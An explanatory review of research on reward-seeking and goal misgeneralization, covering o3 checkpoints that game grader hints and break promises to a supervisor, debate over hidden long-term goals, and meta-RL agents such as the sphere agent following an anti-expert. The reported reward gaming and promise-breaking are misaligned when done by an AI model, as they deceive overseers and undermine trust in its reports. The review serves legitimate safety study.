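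A more direct way to test a model is to tell it in advance what earns reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) reports that, during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded. A follow-up forum post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, studies this kind of reasoning in a simpler task, choosing a number. The prompt gives the model a direct instruction, but a separate field hints that an odd number earns reward. The "gaming rate" is how often the model outputs an odd number when the hint favors odd numbers.

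A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in this training followed the hint more often than an early one, under various wordings of the instruction. It also did so more often than the released o3, which had gone through safety training afterward. The late checkpoint worked out and followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade" but ignored it when the field was called something like "cost" or "loss", so it was not just following any conspicuous hint.

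The post warns that these results are hard to interpret because the model considers almost every reading of the prompt. It might follow the hint because it thinks the hint is what the user really wants. But the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so was misaligned and unwanted, which makes an innocent misreading less likely.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, instead of putting hints in the prompt. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could finish a coding task only by using that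 tool.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. In this test, the late checkpoint was honest mainly when it expected honesty to be rewarded.

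This design reduces the ambiguity about whether a model treats reward as evidence or as a goal. A model might normally follow a grader because the grader's preferences are good evidence of what its developers want. Here the documents describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and the developers' wishes, and the late checkpoint usually followed the grader. The tendency to follow the grader also grew during training in choices of coding style, where neither option is more honest. Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied only one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and that training on the documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs.

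These findings are compatible with the weak effects that Kwon and colleagues found, because a model's behavior could depend heavily on what it is told about its grader and still change very little in response to scores. A model that sees ten scored attempts has to work out what made the good ones better, whereas a hint or a document names the rewarded behavior. The scores also resemble the in-episode reward of an RL² network, while the hints and documents concern what a grader would reward, which is closer to the meta-training objective.

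### Is reward the goal or a means?

A model that follows reward cues might value reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward for some further purpose, such as keeping its developers from changing it. In the second case, its good behavior could end once its developers lost all influence over it. The experiments with invented documents can't show which motive a model has.

Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about which kind of model o3's late checkpoint was. One argued that it seemed to pursue only reward on the current task, because a model with a long-term plan would not take such obvious bait. Taking the bait reveals the misbehavior, which developers can then train out fairly easily.

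One of the researchers behind the experiments replied that nobody can tell. At that stage of training, the model had been under little pressure to appear well behaved. Misbehavior this minor also rarely leads developers to retrain a model in a way that would remove a hidden goal, so a model with such a goal might be able to misbehave without putting that goal at risk. A model might also start out seeking reward as a means to another goal, find that pursuing reward directly works well, and come to do so without thinking about the original goal. The researcher did not believe that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

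The disagreement is about whether cheating in this environment would have any downside for a scheming model, which the toy environment doesn't measure. The simpler explanation is more plausible in this case because the model's abilities are limited, but that reason will be weaker for models that can plan over longer periods. The usual test would be to offer the model a reward for something that only a model without a hidden purpose would do, but this works poorly on a model that reasons at length about what its testers want it to think.

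The behavior may not be directed at a goal. A critic in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argued that Anthropic's Opus does not act as it would if it had a goal such as satisfying the user, and seems instead to be "just obeying an overpowering urge". A reply pointed to the experiments with invented documents. Those experiments are evidence against a fixed urge in o3, because copies of the same checkpoint behaved very differently depending on what they believed the grader wanted. But o3 is a different model from Opus, and a habit of doing whatever the grader seems to want would also fit the results.

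### The missing test on meta-trained agents

Several studies removed reward from the inputs of agents that, unlike these language models, were trained to adapt to new tasks. *MAMBA* (2024) describes an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment. In a test with three rooms, the agent's return fell from 156.2 to 11.5 without the reward input, because it could no longer identify its task. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more varied results. In one navigation task with rare rewards, removing the reward input made little difference when the agent received a ready-made record of the task, but a large difference when it had to gather its own experience. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019), whose method learns a training objective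 instead of an adaptive network, predicts that removing reward would be "disastrous" but doesn't test this.

Like the 2016 control by Wang and colleagues, these results show that adaptation often needs the reward input. They don't show what a network trained with true readings would do with false ones. No flip test on a finished RL² or algorithm distillation network has turned up so far. (The next section describes a related case, in which an agent ignored penalties that it could observe.)

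An ordinary bandit isn't enough for such a test, because the network has no information except the readings. The maze network of 2016 could at least see its target. A simpler version would add a light to the two-task bandit that turns green when a pull pays and red when it doesn't. The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Train an RL² network that receives both the reading and the light, which always agree during training.
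2. Freeze the weights and check that the network earns about 15.2 in 20 pulls on ordinary trials.
3. Flip the readings without changing the payoffs or the light, and record the payoffs and the readings separately.
4. Repeat the test with the light flipped instead, and with each signal removed.

When only the readings are flipped, a network that relies entirely on the light still earns 15.2, and one that relies entirely on the readings earns 4.8. A network that gives both equal weight earns about 10, because the two signals cancel out. Removing the readings would show whether a network that earned 15.2 used them at all.

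A network that followed the false readings might be pursuing high readings, or might just treat the readings as more reliable than the light. To distinguish these explanations, the experiment would have to give the network some way to learn that readings can be false, without the outer learner directly teaching it how to respond. Researchers should also repeat the experiment over many training runs, since nothing in training favors one signal over the other and different random starting weights could lead to different results.

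The same test on an algorithm distillation network would make a useful comparison. Suppose its source algorithm learns from the same bandits, and the records contain both the readings and the light. The two signals then predict the source's next action equally well, just as either helps the RL² network earn reward. If RL² networks followed false readings more often than distilled networks with the same architecture and inputs, training on reward would be the most likely cause.

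## Where the learned objective fails to generalize

In the bandit experiment proposed above, researchers would flip either the reward readings or the light and see which one the network follows. A DeepMind experiment did something similar to flipping the light. The agent received true reward readings throughout, but the partner it had learned to follow led it the wrong way.

### An agent that learned to follow

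Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, placed an agent in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and at least four colored spheres. The agent earns reward by entering the spheres in a particular cyclic order, in either direction, and must discover that order. The first sphere it enters always gives +1. After that, each correct sphere gives +1 and each wrong one gives −1. After a mistake, the agent continues as if the wrong sphere had been its first. Each episode has a new world and a new order, so each trial is a single episode.

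With five spheres there are 12 possible orders, counting both directions as one, so a guess is usually wrong. But the agent often shares the world with an expert, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. The training had four other ingredients:

- **Memory.** The agent is a recurrent network. An earlier paper by the same team, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), adds that it observes its own reward, a feature the team took from the two 2016 papers on meta-reinforcement learning.
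- **Partner dropout.** The expert disappears and reappears at random, so the agent earns more if it remembers the order.
- **An auxiliary loss.** The network also has to predict where its partner is. This trains it to keep track of the partner but gives no reward for following.
- **A curriculum.** The worlds get larger and more cluttered, and the expert less reliably present, as the agent gets better at learning from it.

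The meta-training objective included the auxiliary loss as well as reward. Agents trained without this loss scored zero, as did agents without memory. Agents trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

To decide when to make the tasks harder, the curriculum used a measure of how much the agent gains from the expert:

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

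E is the expert's score. The agent scores A_full when the expert stays throughout, A_half when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo when the agent is alone. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but forgets everything once the expert leaves gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. One that also remembers gets 1, and one that does as well alone as with the expert gets 0.

In a small world without the curriculum, this measure rose to 0.75, approached 1, and then fell back toward 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to try out orders by itself, and it eventually did better than the bot. With the curriculum, the agent never became independent. The measure stayed roughly between 0.75 and 0.85, so the agent still relied heavily on the bot when training ended. In 1,000 test trials, every full circuit it completed went in the direction the expert had shown, although the other direction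 gave the same reward.

### The wrong partner

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired this agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed the bot anyway and collected one penalty after another, scoring far below the 0 or 1 that acting randomly or doing nothing usually earns in this world.

The penalties contained enough information to do much better. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the partner visits A, C, E, B, D:

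| Sphere entered | Reward | Orders still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 12 |
| C | −1 | 6 |
| E | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 |
| D | −1 | 1 |

The first penalty rules out the partner's order, and after three penalties an ideal learner would know the correct one. Over 20 spheres, that learner would score 1 − 3 + 16 = 14, while an agent that kept following the partner would score 1 − 19 = −18.

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They define it as a case where a model's behavior in a new situation fits some goal other than the intended one, even though a little tuning would make the model do the intended task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, which is consistent with Rohin Shah's earlier objection to treating mesa-optimizers as a separate problem. For contrast, Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down, and the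 agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure of capability does less harm, because a stuck agent doesn't seek out penalties.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a statistical version of the distinction. They compare two explanations of a record of behavior τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

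The left-hand sum covers agents, which pursue some reward function R, and the right-hand sum covers "devices", which are policies d that don't pursue anything. The weights η are prior probabilities. If a policy earns little of the intended reward and the agent explanation fits it better than the device explanation, the failure is a failure of goals. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it walked to the goal's former location. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that knew only one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

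Unlike this version, Shah and colleagues' version depends on whether the policy could have done the intended task, which is not obvious for the sphere agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent couldn't solve the task when there was no bot in the world. It may have kept following a bad partner because it couldn't search for the order itself.

This objection has two replies. First, the agent could have beaten its actual score without finding the order, just by staying out of the spheres. Second, in one test in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the bot led correctly for half the episode and then switched to a wrong order. The agent followed it, even though it had already traveled the right route. When the bot vanished at the same point instead, the agent continued on the right route alone. So the agent that followed the bot gave up a route that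 it could remember and that was earning reward, which a lack of searching skill can't explain. The evidence from this test is a plot of a single episode, though, and the result deserves a larger test.

### Why did it keep following?

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's summary for general readers, describes the agent as competently pursuing the goal "follow the red agent", red being the partner's color. This fits most of the results, but "visit the spheres in the order the partner showed" is a better description. When a partner that had shown a wrong route disappeared, the agent repeated the route alone instead of looking for the partner or stopping. The agent also doesn't copy every movement, since it could still work out and remember the best path with up to 30% noise in the expert's movements, even though it had never trained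 with a noisy expert.

The agent could also have the intended goal and a mistaken belief. Its partners in training were always nearly perfect, so it may have been almost certain that partners are right. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one against a wrong partner. An agent following a good partner will sometimes blunder into the wrong sphere, perhaps once in 20 entries, while an agent following an anti-expert gets a penalty almost every time. Each penalty is then about 20 times likelier with a wrong partner, and after n penalties the odds that the partner is wrong are

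$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid n)}{P(\text{right}\mid n)}=\frac{20^n}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

| Penalties | Belief that the partner is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 6 | 98% |

Five penalties should reverse the belief. An episode has time for many more, since an expert bot scored about 23.5 on average in one five-sphere game. An agent still following after 20 penalties would need to have started with odds of more than 10²⁶ to one in favor of that belief.

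Persistence of that kind would rule out the million-to-one belief if a penalty is about 20 times as likely with a wrong partner, as estimated. If the agent made mistakes so often that a penalty was only twice as likely with a wrong partner, reversing the belief would take 20 penalties instead of five. Persistence wouldn't rule out complete certainty, because training contained no wrong partners, and an ideal policy for that task distribution would attribute every penalty to its own mistakes. The wrong belief and the wrong goal would then lead to the same behavior, as in Leike's bandit.

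The episode in which the bot went wrong halfway is harder to explain by certainty. In training, partners were never wrong and the correct order never changed during an episode. When the bot changed its route, either the bot was wrong or the correct order had changed, and the penalties showed that the bot was wrong. An ideal learner that was open to either possibility would have gone back to the old route.

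A simpler explanation is that the network hardly uses its reward input. When the agent follows a good partner, nearly every sphere gives +1, so the reward adds little information beyond the partner's route. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron that fires whenever the agent is inside a sphere, whether or not the reward is positive, but this is weak evidence because they picked out one neuron and others may track reward. Better evidence is that the agent can't find the correct order when it is alone and reward is its only information about that order. The design doesn't explain this failure, since the agent trained without the curriculum did learn to search.

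This explanation fits all the results and needs the fewest assumptions. It is also compatible with the agent having a goal of imitation, at least if "goal" means the behavioral objective. A network that ignores its reward and copies its partner's route has that route as its behavioral objective. The explanation rules out an agent that registers the penalties, understands what they mean and prefers to imitate anyway.

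A good test would be to remove the reward input while the partner is correct. If the score fell, the network was using the reward input and still followed the anti-expert into penalties. That would make a genuine preference for imitation more plausible.

### When the inner learner breaks down

The sphere agent kept its skills and used them for the wrong thing. A test of RL² in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* had a different result. The researchers trained RL² on two simulated control tasks and tested it on those and on a new one. Cheetah is a running robot, Hopper is a robot that hops on one leg, and Lunar is a spacecraft that has to land. They compared it with their own method, MetaGenRL, which learns an objective for training fresh networks. The numbers are average returns:

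| Trained on | Tested on | RL² | MetaGenRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar, Cheetah | Lunar | 283 | 258 |
| Lunar, Cheetah | Cheetah | 2,218 | 2,552 |
| Lunar, Cheetah | Hopper (new) | 5 | 2,363 |
| Cheetah, Hopper | Cheetah | 5,180 | 2,185 |
| Cheetah, Hopper | Hopper | 289 | 2,439 |
| Cheetah, Hopper | Lunar (new) | −479 | 18 |

RL² scored 5 on Hopper after training on the other two tasks, and more steps didn't help. The researchers concluded that its learning rule was "entirely overfitted" to the training environments. They attributed this to RL² not separating the policy from the learning rule.

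The Hopper score is a less clear example than the Lunar score, because RL² got only 289 on Hopper even when Hopper was one of its training tasks. On Lunar, it scored 283 with training and −479 without. The comparison with MetaGenRL is also uneven, because MetaGenRL keeps updating a new network's weights for a million steps in the test environment, while RL² can adapt only through its memory. Two training environments are also very few. A network can do well on them by recognizing which one it is in and running the right controller, without needing a procedure for learning to control an unfamiliar body.

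These scores most naturally suggest that RL²'s inner learner stopped working on Hopper. A low return alone can't rule out that the network was optimizing for some other goal, but nobody has described another task that it was doing well there. If the inner learner did stop working, the scores aren't evidence of what the network's goal was.

### Failures with no reward to observe

Most of the standard examples of goal misgeneralization come from networks that could not have corrected themselves because they did not receive their reward as an input. Langosco and colleagues trained networks without memory to play simple video games from screen images. In one maze game, they rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line in the maze. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the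 way.

The agent found its way through the maze as well as before, so its capabilities had generalized. In every training maze, it could earn the reward by pursuing either "reach the yellow thing" or "reach the line". The agent therefore did what it should if the designers wanted it to reach yellow things, but it was inner misaligned by Leike's definition if they wanted it to reach lines.

A related result from the game CoinRun shows why it can be a mistake to look for a single objective inside a trained system. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The system also had a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. When the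 researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that the critic rated highest. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so using the critic to predict the agent's behavior would have given the wrong answer. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and the results can be explained without an inner search.

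Shah and colleagues also give an example from in-context learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the model had to ask for the values of exactly two unknowns. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. With none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its prompt told it to give the answer once all values were known. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question. Copying explains this behavior at least as well, since every example in the prompt begins with a question, and Kwon and colleagues found that language models repeat material from their prompts even when that material has a low score.

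The following table compares the cases at the level of training, of the reward available during the test, and of behavior:

| Case | What training scored | Reward the network saw in the test | Behavioral objective that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere agent | Correct spheres, plus tracking the partner | True penalties | Visit spheres in the order shown |
| RL² on Hopper | Return on two other tasks | True rewards | None evident |
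| Maze with gem | Reaching a yellow line | None | Reach the yellow object |
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | None | Move right |
| Gopher | Predicting text | None | Ask at least one question |

Only the sphere agent had working skills and true rewards and still did the wrong thing, so it is the only case here that provides much evidence about whether an inner learner pursues its in-episode reward. This agent did not, at least when a partner was leading it elsewhere. A network that had learned to maximize its reward readings would be expected to do the opposite. But in training, the agent had a partner that was nearly always a better guide than those readings, and the 2016 bandit tasks included no such partner.

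### Changing what training covers

Bhoopchand and colleagues were not surprised by the failure, since the agent had only met near-perfect experts. They suggest training with many kinds of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. They didn't test this, but similar changes have worked in simpler settings. In CoinRun, agents became much more likely to go for the coin once 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In another game, Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased the agents. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while those trained on 100-step episodes mostly went back to the apples.

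A few unusual cases in training may not teach the agent to handle them if the outer learner optimizes only the average score. Suppose one training trial in 1,000 has a wrong partner. With 20 spheres per trial, an agent that always follows its partner scores −18 in that trial, and the careful learner scores 14. Averaged over all trials, the 32-point difference is only 0.032 points per trial, compared with a score of 20 in a normal trial. Training could easily stop before it removed such a small difference.

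Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a different training objective for this reason. The regret of a policy π in a situation θ is how far it falls short of the best possible return there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

V is the expected return. Minimax training aims for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the situations, rather than the policy with the highest average return. With a wrong partner, an agent that already knows the order scores 20, the best possible score. The agent that always follows has a regret of 38, so an adversary would keep choosing wrong partners until the agent changed its policy. The careful learner has a regret of 6, from the three penalties it received while learning the order.

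Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two results about policies that are within a margin ε of optimal, when returns run from 0 to 1. First, if situations that separate the intended goal from a substitute make up at most a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the substitute can be nearly optimal on average in training and still do badly after deployment. Second, a policy within ε of the best minimax regret stays within ε of optimal however the mix of situations changes. This guarantee assumes the policy can see which situation it is in. For agents that have to find out, as in all meta-reinforcement learning, the guarantee is weaker, allowing for unavoidable regret like the careful learner's 6 points.

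In the experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese or open chests in a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in two of the three games unless around 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the right goal. In the third game, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods raised the share of such mazes during training and usually produced the right goal where ordinary training failed. The best of them worked in every game even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze.

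This is good evidence that the choice of training objective affects which goals survive, even when the reward function is the same. But in the game with chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. High scores were rare in the mazes that mattered, so the method underestimated how far the agent fell short. The networks also had no memory, so the experiments don't test whether minimax training would give an inner learner better habits.

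An adversary could help the sphere agent only if it had anti-experts to choose as partners. A designer would have to build these into the simulator or give the adversary a way to create them. Similarly, when none of the original training mazes separated the goals, the regret-based methods worked only if they could edit mazes so that they did.
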